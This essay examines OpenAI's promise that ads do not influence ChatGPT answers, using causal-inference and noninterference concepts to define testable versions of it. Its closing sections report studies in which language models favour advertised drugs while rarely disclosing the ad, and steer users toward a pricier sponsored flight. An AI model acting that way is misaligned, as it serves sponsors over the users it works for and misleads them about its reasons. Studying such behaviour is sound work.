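# Turning the claim that ads do not influence chatbot answers into a testable causal statement

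## How ads reach chatbot users

OpenAI's ChatGPT has carried advertisements since February 2026. People now ask chatbots many of the questions they once typed into a search engine, such as which running shoes suit a beginner or where to stay near Yosemite. Here, an *ad* is a paid, labelled placement that appears with a chatbot's answer. A brand mentioned in the answer itself is not an ad, even if the brand's owner also buys ads.

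The first ads came with an assurance to users. Its central sentence, from OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), is "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." This is a causal claim. Whether it is true depends on what change we imagine, what we hold fixed, and what we count as an answer, but the sentence doesn't specify any of these. The gaps are easier to see once we know who gets ads, how ChatGPT produces an answer, and how an ad is placed below it.

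### The rollout

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 with logged-in adults in the United States on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. The Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans have no ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18.

Some conversations on eligible plans cannot carry ads. In February, OpenAI ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics", giving health, mental health and politics as examples. It has since made the distinction more specific. Ritendra Datta, an engineering lead at OpenAI, told AdExchanger that the company trains models to distinguish conversations in which people discuss their own mental health, which may not carry ads, from those in which people are learning about mental illness in general, which might.

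ChatGPT's ad business grew quickly. In late March it had just over 600 advertisers and annualised revenue of $100 million, and ads were reaching fewer than a fifth of the users eligible to see them, according to The Next Web (2026). On 5 May OpenAI opened a self-service tool to advertisers and let them pay by the click (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by 31 August, from "tens of thousands of advertisers" in more than 40 countries. It also reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, a figure that includes people who do not see ads.

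The October figures are higher again. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the programme in 89 countries, and *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports more than 100,000 advertisers. The advertiser count is cumulative since launch, so presumably fewer are active at any one time.

"Annualised" revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its recent pace. A rate of $1 billion therefore means roughly $83 million a month, and OpenAI had not yet earned $1 billion from ads. Its goals are $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). If ad revenue never came in faster before 31 August than it did on that day, OpenAI earned at most about $550 million in the first 200 days. To reach its 2026 goal, it would then need close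 to $2 billion in the last four months of the year, nearly six times the August pace.

This explains why outsiders want more than an assurance, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI has changed an answer to suit advertisers. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* predicts that people will judge the pledge by what the ads business does when the $2.5 billion target becomes harder to hit. Some of the pressure comes from partners, who sometimes ask for things that "we just can't" do, as Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetisation, said in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*.

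### How ChatGPT produces an answer

The answers come from a large language model. Given some text, the model computes the probability of each word or part of a word that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

The probabilities depend first on the model's weights, the numbers (many billions in current models) that the model uses to turn input text into probabilities. Developers set the weights in training, first by adjusting them until the model predicts a vast collection of text well, then by adjusting them further with examples and ratings of good answers. The weights then stay fixed until the company trains or releases another version. If a model tends to name one shoe brand before another when nothing in its input favors either, that tendency comes from the weights and is the same for every user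 of that version.

The context window, the text that the model reads before it answers, differs from user to user. It holds the user's question and the earlier turns of the conversation. It can also hold hidden instructions from the company and notes the product has saved about the user. With the weights fixed, an ad can change the wording of an answer only if something about the ad gets into this text, or if the ad changes what the software around the model does, for instance by causing it to send the question to a different model.

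Training data goes out of date, so it is not a reliable source for details such as this week's prices. For many questions, the software therefore searches the web or a product database and copies the results into the context window, a step called retrieval. The retrieved products or sources form the *candidate set*, from which the model chooses what to mention. A product outside this set can still appear in the answer if it was in the training data, but it is less likely to. Whoever controls the database can therefore influence the answer before the model starts writing it.

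Chance also affects the answer, because the software usually picks each piece of text at random, with more probable pieces picked more often. Suppose that, where the answer names its first shoe, the model gives brand A a probability of 50%, brand B 30% and brand C 20%. Someone who asks the same question in ten new conversations will see B named first about three times, even though the weights and the context haven't changed. A user who sees B in the answer and an ad for B below it, and whose friend sees neither, has therefore learned very little about whether the ad influenced the answer.

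### How ChatGPT's ad system works

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI described the system that picks the ads in a post by Datta and his colleague Karthik Gopalratnam, listed on its *Engineering* page as *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. The trade press has covered the post and interviewed the people who built the system, and the accounts agree on most of the steps.

A second language model, which OpenAI calls the orchestrator, reads the same conversation as the model that writes the answer. It condenses the conversation and writes search queries for things the user might want to buy. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* repeats an example from the post in which a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator may then produce the query "shoes appropriate for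 hiking trip", although the user never connected the two topics.

When ad personalisation is on, the orchestrator also uses what OpenAI considers non-sensitive information from past conversations. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for the ads, told AdExchanger that an ad for discounted hiking shoes might then appear days later, in a conversation about revising a work email. Reports differ on whether users must opt in. AdExchanger refers to users who have "opted into" personalised ads, while Digiday reports that the wider signals apply unless a user switches them off. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland will not get personalised ads at first.

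The queries go to an index of ads. The system turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for ads with similar embeddings. It then removes ads that break a policy, fall outside the advertiser's targeting, exceed a budget or duplicate one another, and scores the rest for relevance and for how likely the user is to engage with them. The highest-scoring ads go into an auction.

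OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the textbook form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays the lowest amount that would still have won. For example, if one advertiser bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, its total score is 2.0, and if another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, its total score is 2.4. The lower bidder wins and pays $2.50, because $2.50 times 0.8 equals the rival's 2.0. Since the price depends on the rival's score and not on the winner's own bid, advertisers have little reason to understate what a click is worth to them. Awan told AdExchanger that this was the reason for a design "very similar" to a second-price auction, and he confirmed that a higher bid can lose to a more relevant ad.

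The accounts conflict on how the final ad is chosen. AdExchanger reports that the orchestrator decides, after checking that the ad would be of value to the user. EconoTimes and Search Engine Journal report that the auction makes the final selection and sets the price. The difference matters little for the promise to users, because in both accounts the ad is chosen outside the model that writes the answer.

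The winning ad appears below the answer with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and an image. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. The system drops the ad if it arrives too late to display or fails a final suitability check. The post calls showing no ad "an ordinary, successful outcome". A delay or breakdown on the advertising side does not hold up the answer.

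This independence in timing is the most informative detail in the description. If the answer model starts writing before the auction has finished, the winning ad can hardly be part of what the model reads for that answer. But in a longer conversation, the ad under the first answer exists well before the second answer does. OpenAI also always knows which companies are its advertisers, so timing alone cannot rule out that this knowledge reaches the answer.

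All of this is the company's own account, as Osmundson points out, though outsiders have checked some of it. *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* reports on network traffic from phones whose owners had agreed to the recording. The ads arrived in the same stream as the answer, but in separate blocks of data clearly labeled by type. One account got six different ads in six conversations, each roughly matching the topic (a user planning a visit to the Great Wall got an offer of Chinese food delivery from Grubhub). The recording confirms that OpenAI packages ads and answers separately when it sends them. It cannot show what happened on OpenAI's servers beforehand, and an answer influenced by ads would look the same in transit as one that was not.

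*OpenAI's New Business Model*, a January 2026 critique from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot check whether OpenAI has tuned the answers to favour one product over another, because they have no access to the training data or to the later adjustment of the model. Advertisers cannot check this either. OpenAI gives them totals of views, clicks and purchases, and Vijaye Raji, its chief technology officer of applications, has said that they should not expect reports on the prompts behind their ads.

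OpenAI itself sees much more. The recorded traffic included encrypted markers on each ad link and tracking code on merchants' websites that reports product views back to OpenAI, with a cookie that lasts 30 days. The company can therefore follow a user from a conversation to an ad click to the merchant's website. It needs such records to bill advertisers and improve its ads, but the description of the ad system does not show whether records of this kind are also used to train the model that writes the answers.

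It is also becoming harder to say what counts as the chatbot's answer. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The agent's replies are chatbot text inside ChatGPT that a company has paid to place there. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that two outside ad-sales firms would help fill empty slots, still through OpenAI's ad system. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* is about an assistant that makes suggestions unprompted and can buy things for its user. OpenAI says that it does not use information from dots to target ads. If OpenAI ever sells ad placements in dots, there may be no separate answer for an ad to appear below.

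### Three readings of the promise

OpenAI's sentence could mean that, while the model's weights stay fixed, no single answer changes because of an ad or a company's *advertiser status* (whether it is currently paying OpenAI for ads). Such a change would be *per-response influence*. The sentence could also mean that the model has not changed through training or product decisions that drew on signals shaped by advertising, such as records of what users clicked or how often they came back. Such a change would be *training-time influence*. Or it could mean that OpenAI's commercial relationships, which include checkout fees, product feeds, apps and content licences as well as ads, do not affect which products and sources can appear in answers. Such an effect would be *coverage influence*.

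OpenAI describes using separate models and code for ads and answers, which is relevant to whether ads influence an individual response. A company could keep the two systems entirely separate and drop every late ad, but still train the answer model on clicks that ads had influenced or fill the candidate set from its business partners' catalogues.

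## What it means for an ad to influence an answer

All three readings compare the answer a user received with the answer the same user would have received if something about the advertising had been different. Nobody sees the second answer, but statisticians and computer scientists have developed methods for reasoning about such comparisons, and these methods show what OpenAI's sentence leaves unspecified.

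### Potential outcomes

The usual starting point is an account of causation that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, credits to his fellow statistician Donald Rubin. It begins with a population of units, the things on which a cause can act, and two treatments, t and c. Each unit could receive either treatment. With chatbot ads, a unit might be one conversation, t might be showing an ad for brand B, and c might be showing no ad. Each unit u then has two potential outcomes: Y(u, t), the outcome with the ad, and Y(u, c), the outcome without it. The effect of the ad on that conversation is the difference:

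Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

Let Y be 1 if the answer mentions brand B and 0 if it does not. If the model would mention B only when the ad is present, the ad's effect on Y is 1. If the model would mention B either way, the effect is 0, even though the user sees B in the answer and an ad for B below it.

Holland stresses that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. "The ad influenced the answer" is incomplete until we add "compared with no ad" or "compared with a rival's ad", and the two comparisons can give different results. Suppose a chatbot shortens its answers whenever any ad is on the screen, and so mentions fewer brands. A brand's ad then has an effect compared with no ad, but none compared with a rival's ad.

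Only one of the two potential outcomes happens, so nobody can observe the effect on a single unit. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In everyday life, people get around it by assuming that things would otherwise have stayed the same. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a light switch feels sure that it turned on the light, because the room was dark a moment ago and they assume it would have stayed dark. They would be less sure if the light had been flickering all evening. A chatbot is more like the flickering light, because it can give different answers to the same question when nothing has changed. The alternative is to estimate an average effect over many units, some with the ad and some without.

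A causal claim therefore needs a treatment, a contrast, an outcome, a population and a list of what stays the same. A complete claim might be that, among adults on ChatGPT's Free plan who ask about running shoes, showing brand B's ad under the first answer, instead of no ad, does not change the probability that the second answer mentions B, provided that the model's weights and the user's messages are the same. Statisticians call the quantity in such a claim the estimand, which here is the difference between the probabilities of a mention with and without the ad. OpenAI's sentence contains a treatment ("ads"), an outcome ("the answers") and perhaps a population ("you"), but it does not specify a contrast or what stays the same.

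### Why correlation proves nothing here

A model may mention a brand more often when the brand's ad appears even if the ad does not influence the answer, because the ad system tries to match ads to conversations. A question about running shoes makes the model more likely to mention a shoe brand and the ad system more likely to show that brand's ad. The question is a common cause of both, which statisticians call confounding. Comparing conversations with and without the ad therefore cannot show whether the promise holds.

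In an imaginary set of 1,000 conversations, 200 are about running shoes. The model mentions one shoe brand in 50% of its answers about shoes and 1% of its other answers. The brand's ad appears in 80% of the shoe conversations and 5% of the others. By construction, the ad has no effect on the answers. Some counts in the table are fractional because they are expected values.

| Topic | Conversations with the ad | Of these, brand mentioned | Conversations without the ad | Of these, brand mentioned |
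|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Other | 40 | 0.4 | 760 | 7.6 |
| All | 200 | 80.4 (40.2%) | 800 | 27.6 (3.45%) |

The model mentions the brand in about 40% of the conversations with the ad and 3.5% of those without it. The whole gap comes from the mix of topics, since shoe conversations make up 80% of those with the ad but only 5% of those without it. Holland calls a gap like this the prima facie causal effect. Here it is almost 37 percentage points, although the true average effect is zero.

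Confounding can also hide a real effect or reverse its apparent direction. Suppose the ad in the example instead halves the brand's chances of being mentioned in shoe conversations, from 50% to 25%, with the other numbers unchanged. The model then mentions the brand in 20.2% of the conversations with the ad and still only 3.45% of those without it. Someone comparing screenshots would conclude that the ad helps the brand, when it does considerable harm.

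Comparing shoe conversations only with other shoe conversations solves the problem if nothing but the topic links the ad to the answer. The comparison works in the original example, where the model mentions the brand in half of the shoe conversations with or without the ad. But in practice there may be another link. According to OpenAI's help page for users, when personalisation is on, the signals for choosing an ad can include the current conversation, "including personalized model responses", so the model's own replies can affect which ad appears.

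Suppose the ad system reads each reply before picking an ad, and shows the brand's ad in 90% of the shoe conversations where the reply mentioned the brand and 70% of those where it did not. The ad still appears in 80% of shoe conversations overall, but the model mentioned the brand in 90 of the 160 shoe conversations with the ad (56%) and only 10 of the 40 without it (25%). The ad again has no effect on the answer. The gap arises because the answer affects whether the ad appears, so sorting conversations by topic does not remove it.

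Random assignment deals with both problems. If a coin toss decides whether the ad appears, neither the topic nor an earlier reply can make the ad more likely, and the difference between the groups with and without the ad estimates its average effect.

### Strict independence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses a notation that distinguishes observing an ad from placing one. P(Y | A = ad) is the probability of outcome Y in conversations where the ad appeared. P(Y | do(A = ad)) is the probability of Y if someone made the ad appear. In the first version of the shoe example, P(Y | A = ad) is 40.2%. If someone forced the ad into all 1,000 conversations, the model would mention the brand in 100 shoe answers and 8 others, so P(Y | do(A = ad)) is 10.8%. The model would do the same if someone removed the ad from every conversation. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001),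 Pearl treats this notation and Rubin's as interchangeable for such quantities.

Since the software samples its answers, an ad can influence them by changing their probabilities, whether or not a particular user notices anything. The strictest form of the promise is therefore an equation between probability distributions:

P(Y | do(A = a), X = x) = P(Y | do(A = a′), X = x)

Here A is the advertising treatment, a and a′ are any two values it could take, Y is the answer, and x is the conversation so far. The equation must hold for every x. If Y is the full text of the answer and has the same distribution under a and a′, then so does every feature of the answer, including which brand comes first and how warmly the model describes it. A match on one feature does not guarantee a match on the full text, because the model could mention a brand equally often with and without the ad but praise it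 more when the ad is there.

In an earlier example, the model had a 30% probability of putting brand B first. If B's ad raised this to 33%, the equation would fail, even though only about three answers in a hundred would change. Strict independence allows no difference at all, but a promise that a company can keep in practice may need to allow some.

X should contain what the user has written and what the model has already replied, but not the company's hidden instructions or search results, because advertising could influence the answer through either of these. Suppose the company added a list of its advertisers to the hidden instructions. If we compared only conversations with identical hidden instructions, we would find no influence, because we would have held the list fixed.

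Even strict independence does not guarantee that the user would have received the same words without the ad. Suppose that the ad system and the answer model draw random numbers from one shared list. Showing an ad uses up a number, so the model gets the next one and may word its answer differently. The ad has then changed this answer, but no brand's chances are better or worse, and the user seems to have no reason to complain. Under equality of distributions, this counts as no influence, which seems right.

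### Effects that cancel

Ads can influence a chatbot's answers even if a well-designed experiment finds an average effect of zero. For example, suppose half the conversations about running shoes come from new users and half from long-standing ones. Without the ad, the model mentions the brand to 50% of each group. With the ad, it mentions the brand to 60% of new users and 40% of long-standing users. The overall rate is 50% in both cases, so the average effect is zero, but the ad has changed the rate in each group by ten percentage points.

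The effects of ads can cancel out even if ads work the same way on all kinds of people. Suppose the model recommends one of two shoe brands, A or B, in every answer, and without ads it recommends each half the time. The company then sells ads to both brands, and the model now has a 60% chance of recommending whichever brand is advertised in the conversation. If A's ad appears in half of the conversations and B's in the other half, the model still recommends each brand in half of its answers. Tracking how often the model recommends each brand would show no change after the launch of ads, even though each ad makes the model more likely to recommend the advertised brand.

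Statisticians argued over a similar question in 1935. As Holland recounts, Ronald Fisher wanted to test whether a treatment had no effect on any unit, while Jerzy Neyman wanted to test whether the average effect was zero. Their units were plots of land, and Neyman found the effects on single plots "uninteresting and academic" as long as the average yields were the same. That view is reasonable for a farmer, who harvests the whole field, but it fits a promise to users badly. OpenAI's sentence is about the answers that ChatGPT gives "you", and a user whom an ad has steered toward B gets no benefit if the same ad steers someone else away from B. Strict independence is closer to Fisher's hypothesis because it must hold in every conversation.

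As a partial check, Holland suggests dividing the population into groups and estimating the average effect in each. If the averages differ between groups, the overall average hides those differences. If they are all zero, the case for no influence is stronger, but effects could still cancel out within the groups.

### Noninterference

Noninterference, a property from computer security, is very close to strict independence. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, wanted a simple way to state requirements such as "nothing done with secret files may affect what ordinary users see". They defined one group of users as noninterfering with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. Deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands to the system must therefore leave the output that the second group sees exactly the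 same. In one of their examples, the commands that create, change or delete a certain file do not interfere with a certain user. If the file did not exist at the start, that user will always find that it doesn't exist, even if someone else has since created it.

For chatbot ads, the first group is the advertisers and the second is the people reading the answers. It would be too strict to require that the answers stay the same when we delete every command an advertiser ever sent, because a shoe company also publishes product pages, which the chatbot may search and which ought to affect the answers. Goguen and Meseguer's definition also applies to a group together with a particular set of commands, so we can include uploading ads, placing bids and paying for clicks in the set, but exclude publishing a web page.

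The original definition also needs two adjustments. It assumes a deterministic system, in which the same commands always produce the same output, and it covers everything the user sees, which would include the ads. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) makes both adjustments. It uses a probabilistic version of noninterference, which requires equal distributions of outputs instead of equal outputs. It also allows a channel to be any part of a page, such as the box that holds an ad, so we can apply the requirement to the answer and leave out the ad slot.

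Tschantz and colleagues studied influence in the opposite direction, from what people do on the web to the ads that Google shows them. Their main theorem, which applies in both directions, is that a system has interference if and only if, for some fixed sequence of the other inputs, the protected inputs have a causal effect on the outputs. A security engineer who proves noninterference between advertising commands and answers has therefore proved that the commands have no causal effect on the answers, and an experimenter who finds such an effect has found a violation of noninterference.

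Whether a system satisfies noninterference depends on where we draw its boundary. Google might pass information about a visitor to an advertiser, who then changes what it sends back to Google. The information then affects the combined system of Google and its advertisers, although Google on its own might satisfy noninterference. Chatbots have a similar loop. A large ad campaign leads bloggers to review a shoe, the chatbot's search finds the reviews, and the model starts to recommend the shoe. The campaign has influenced the answers, even though no advertising data has passed between parts of OpenAI's system.

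### Three treatments that "ads" could refer to

The treatment in OpenAI's sentence could be the particular ad that appears in a conversation. According to the help page, ChatGPT cannot see the ads by default, which would rule out the most direct route. The exception is when a user selects "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, which passes the ad to the model so that it can answer questions about it. The answer then depends on the ad, as the user wants it to, so strict independence fails. A careful version of the promise would exclude these conversations from its population or make a separate claim about them. An ad can also affect the conversation through the user, if they notice it and ask about the brand. The equation above does not count this as influence, because x includes the user's messages.

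The treatment could instead be whether a brand is a current advertiser. Suppose a chatbot's hidden instructions list current advertisers, and the model mentions a shoe brand in 60% of its shoe answers while the brand is on the list and 50% while it isn't. An experiment that switches the brand's ad on and off in individual conversations would find no effect, because the brand stays on the list, and is mentioned in 60% of answers, even when its ad isn't shown.

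OpenAI's help page seems to address this possibility by adding that advertisers "have no ability to shape, rank, or alter ChatGPT's responses". This describes what advertisers are able to do, so it would still be true if OpenAI chose to favour its advertisers without being asked.

To test the effect of advertiser status, we have to compare a brand that pays with the same brand when it does not pay, because models treat brands differently for other reasons. Wang, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) measured such differences in a related setting in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*. They asked two language models to rate how well ads matched search queries, using 2,000 retail ads and 878 job ads from real logs, and replaced only the advertiser's name. They used only queries that did not mention a company, so that the swap would not change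 how well the ad fitted the query. The ratings changed with the name, and in the selected comparisons two widely recognised companies generally did better than others, although nobody had paid for them to be preferred. A chatbot could favour large advertisers in the same way simply because they tend to be famous.

The broadest candidate cause is the existence of an advertising business. The contrast is a world in which OpenAI sells no ads, which is much harder to define. Holland argues that a cause must be something that could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. He and Rubin summed this up as "no causation without manipulation", though Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, asks whether researchers keep to it. An ad business meets this condition because a company can decide not to have one. But we would also have to specify what the company does without the ad revenue.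 It might raise subscription prices, limit free use or train smaller models, and each of these would lead to different answers.

On this reading, the promise is almost certainly false. OpenAI says on its help page that ads can support broader access to ChatGPT and continued investment in it. If that investment improves the product, the ad business has changed the answers, presumably for the better.

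Turning ads off on the Free plan removes them only from that user's conversations. The company and its model remain the same, so the setting doesn't show how a ChatGPT without advertising would answer. The user may also lose features such as deep research, and that loss could change the answers.

### Direct and total effects

One treatment can have several different effects on one outcome, depending on which routes between them we count. Pearl illustrates this with discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex might affect a hiring decision directly, or it might affect the applicant's qualifications, which then affect the decision. In a US court ruling that Pearl quotes, the question is whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and "everything else had been the same". This question is about the direct effect. The total effect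 also includes the route through qualifications.

A causal graph for ads connects advertiser status, the candidate set and the answer. One arrow goes directly from advertiser status to the answer, for example because the model has a list of advertisers and is more likely to recommend them. Another goes from advertiser status to the candidate set, for example because the company adds its advertisers' catalogues to the product database. A third goes from the candidate set to the answer.

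Suppose a small brand enters the candidate set only if it pays for ads. If the brand is outside the set, the model never mentions it. If the brand were in the set, the model would mention it in 30% of answers without payment and 50% with payment. From these invented numbers, we can calculate four different values for advertising's influence, depending on how we define influence.

| Effect of paying | Comparison | Size |
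|---|---|---|
| Total | Paying and in the set, against not paying and outside it | 50 − 0 = 50 points |
| Controlled direct | Paying against not paying, in the set both times | 50 − 30 = 20 points |
| Natural direct | Paying against not paying, outside the set both times | 0 − 0 = 0 points |
| Indirect | In the set against outside it, not paying both times | 30 − 0 = 30 points |

The two direct effects hold different candidate sets fixed. For the controlled direct effect, we choose a set and impose it in both cases. For the natural direct effect, we keep the set that would have come about without payment. That set does not include the brand, so the model's preference for advertisers cannot help it. (*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) reports that James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the same quantity in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, before Pearl gave it its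 current name.) The natural direct effect and the indirect effect add up to only 30 of the 50 points because the other 20 arise only when the brand both pays and is in the set.

A company that ran this system could correctly report a direct effect of zero. Completely separating the ad system from the answer model would remove only the arrow from advertiser status to the answer. The model would still mention the brand in 30% of answers if the brand paid and in none if it did not.

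The total effect can also mislead because effects through different routes can cancel out, just as effects on different users can. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes clots, so its total effect could be small even if the pill directly raised the risk. Similarly, a chatbot might favor advertisers in its answers but also drop a brand's page from its search results whenever the brand's ad is shown, to avoid showing the same link twice. The brand could end up no better off even though advertising had changed the user's answer in two ways.

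For a promise to users, the total effect is still the better starting point, since a user who gets a worse recommendation has no reason to care how the ad caused it. But the total effect includes routes that no chatbot company can block, such as the bloggers' reviews. Pearl shows how to define an effect through only chosen routes. A promise would reasonably cover every route that runs through the company's own systems and decisions, which includes the candidate set but excludes what bloggers write.

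### Whether influence requires intent

Someone could object that this is not what people mean by influence. When voters ask whether a donor influenced a senator, they want to know whether money bought a vote, not whether a fundraiser changed the senator's schedule. Users may likewise take the promise to mean that OpenAI does not sell favourable answers, in which case a change that nobody paid for or intended would not break it.

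Intent is not part of the causal reading. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference* quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who described a cause as "something that makes a difference" compared with what would have happened without it. Under this definition, some changes that hardly anyone would mind count as influence. If the ad system made OpenAI's servers busier, and the software sent some questions to a smaller model to save time, ads would influence answers without favouring any brand.

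This is a good reason to choose the outcome carefully. A promise could cover which brands the model mentions, in what order and how favourably, and leave out differences in wording or length that don't favour any brand. A slower server would then break the promise only if it changed how the model presented brands.

OpenAI's claim is better read as being about causes than about intent. A model that learned from clicks to recommend advertisers would mislead users just as much if nobody at the company had wanted it to. The subject of OpenAI's sentence is also "ads", which have no intentions. Even payment for favour depends on a counterfactual, because a brand has gained favour by paying only if the model would have treated it less well without the payment.

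Suppose a shoe company pays a chatbot provider for a recommendation the model would have made anyway. The payment doesn't change the answer, so it has no influence in the causal sense, but most users would still think the provider had betrayed them. A provider that wants to rule out such payments also has to make a promise about what it accepts money for.

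## Influence on a single response

On its narrowest reading, OpenAI's sentence is about influence on a single response. This covers two different effects, one from the ad in a conversation and one from a company's status as an advertiser. The comparison for each effect keeps the model's weights and the conversation the same.

As before, let Y be 1 if the answer mentions brand B and 0 if it does not, let A be the ad, and let x be the conversation so far. If S is B's advertiser status, the two effects are:

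Effect of the ad = P(Y = 1 | do(A = B's ad, X = x)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = no ad, X = x))

Effect of status = P(Y = 1 | do(S = paying, X = x)) − P(Y = 1 | do(S = not paying, X = x))

For the effect of status, we also keep the ad slot empty and change only whether the company's records list B as an advertiser. B's shoes, web pages and reputation stay the same. Putting x inside the do(...) means that we impose the same messages in both cases instead of waiting for users to write them. This matters when an earlier ad could have affected what a user writes.

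The hidden instructions and the search results can vary, as with strict independence, but the contents of the product database are held fixed. Adding advertisers' catalogues to the database is coverage influence, while moving an advertiser's shoe up the search results for one question is per-response influence. Y can also stand for something other than a mention, such as whether the answer recommends B or how warmly it describes B.

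### How an ad could reach the answer

An ad can influence a response most directly through the context window. If the software copies the ad's text into it, the model processes the ad along with the user's question, and the ad can change the probability of every word that follows. If ChatGPT cannot see ads by default, as OpenAI states, then by default the ads OpenAI sells cannot influence a response this way.

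Ad text can also come from web pages that the chatbot retrieves, or from outside programs that the model calls for data. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures servers of this second kind that deliver ads to AI agents. OpenAI's promise presumably doesn't cover ads it did not sell, but their effect on the answer could be the same.

Advertiser status can affect an answer even if the model receives no ad text and no list of advertisers in its hidden instructions. It could act through the ranker, the software that orders search results before the model receives them. Suppose the ranker scores each shoe for relevance from 0 to 1, adds 0.05 if the maker advertises, and passes the top five shoes to the model. An advertiser's shoe with a relevance of 0.70 would have come sixth, just behind a non-advertiser's shoe with 0.72, but the bonus raises its score to 0.75 and moves it into the top five. The bonus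 matters only when scores are close, so it would not help a shoe with a relevance of 0.40.

An ad can also reach a later answer in the same conversation. For each new answer, the software assembles the context window from a record of the conversation. If that record includes everything that appeared on the user's screen, the ad becomes part of the input to the next answer. Ads reach users' phones in separate blocks of data, so they would be easy to leave out, but the recorded traffic doesn't show whether OpenAI does so. Saved memories could also carry an ad into other conversations, though OpenAI says that hiding, reporting, viewing or clicking an ad adds nothing to a user's ChatGPT memory.

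Finally, an ad can prompt the user to ask about B. The definition excludes this route by fixing the user's messages, but comparing conversations with the same messages can still mislead, because the ad changes who sends them. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users already own B's shoes, that ChatGPT has saved a note of this, and that all 100 ask about B whether or not they see an ad. Another 100 users ask about B only if they see the ad. With or without the ad, the model recommends B to 80% of the owners who ask and 40% of the others. It therefore recommends B in 80 of 100 such conversations (80%) without the ad and in 120 of 200 (60%) with it.

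A researcher who assigned the ad at random and compared only users who sent the same question would conclude that the ad makes the model less favourable to B. One who counted recommendations across all users would find that the ad raises them by half, from 80 to 120. Neither result shows per-response influence, because the ad changes only who asks and does not change the answer to any user's question. To measure per-response influence, the researcher has to write the conversation in advance and run it with and without the ad.

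### When the model can see the ad

In *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence* (The Lancet Digital Health, November 2026), Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues tested how ad text in the context window affects a model's responses. According to HealthDay (2026), they gave 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic identical clinical cases, either alone or immediately after a clearly labelled ad for a real drug. The four experiments covered 33 medical scenarios and produced 258,559 responses.

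HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports that models that had to recommend one of four named drugs chose the advertised one 35.0% of the time without the ad and 47.6% of the time with it, an average effect of 12.6 percentage points. In four combinations of a model and a scenario, the model never chose the drug without the ad and always chose it with the ad. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that, in an earlier report by the same researchers, Google's models shifted most on average, followed by OpenAI's, while Anthropic's changed comparatively little.

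The ads did not clearly increase endorsements of supplements or the choice of a drug that was worse for the patient. They seem mostly to have influenced which treatment the model chose when more than one was reasonable. As Omar pointed out, this makes the influence hard to notice, because the answer can be medically sound with or without the ad. A doctor who checked every response for errors might find none, even if the ad had determined which drug the model named.

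The models' own explanations are not a reliable guide either. In a subset of written responses, the models acknowledged the ad only 29.9% of the time. Responses that chose the advertised drug also contained 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% for other responses. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because a response that recommends a drug will usually list its benefits, and the ad probably lists many of the same ones. Some overlap would therefore occur even if the model had never received the ad.

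ChatGPT should not show ads in these conversations, since OpenAI excludes personal health. But tie-breaking may matter more for the products that OpenAI does allow to be advertised near its answers. A beginner can run comfortably in any of a dozen shoes, so an ad could often decide which of several similar options ChatGPT recommends.

### When the model knows who pays

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied how models respond when their hidden instructions identify sponsors. They set up models as flight-booking assistants for a company that earns commission from certain airlines. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the model give those airlines' flights priority. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines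 at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward a famous airline could not explain the results.

Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and to 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged.

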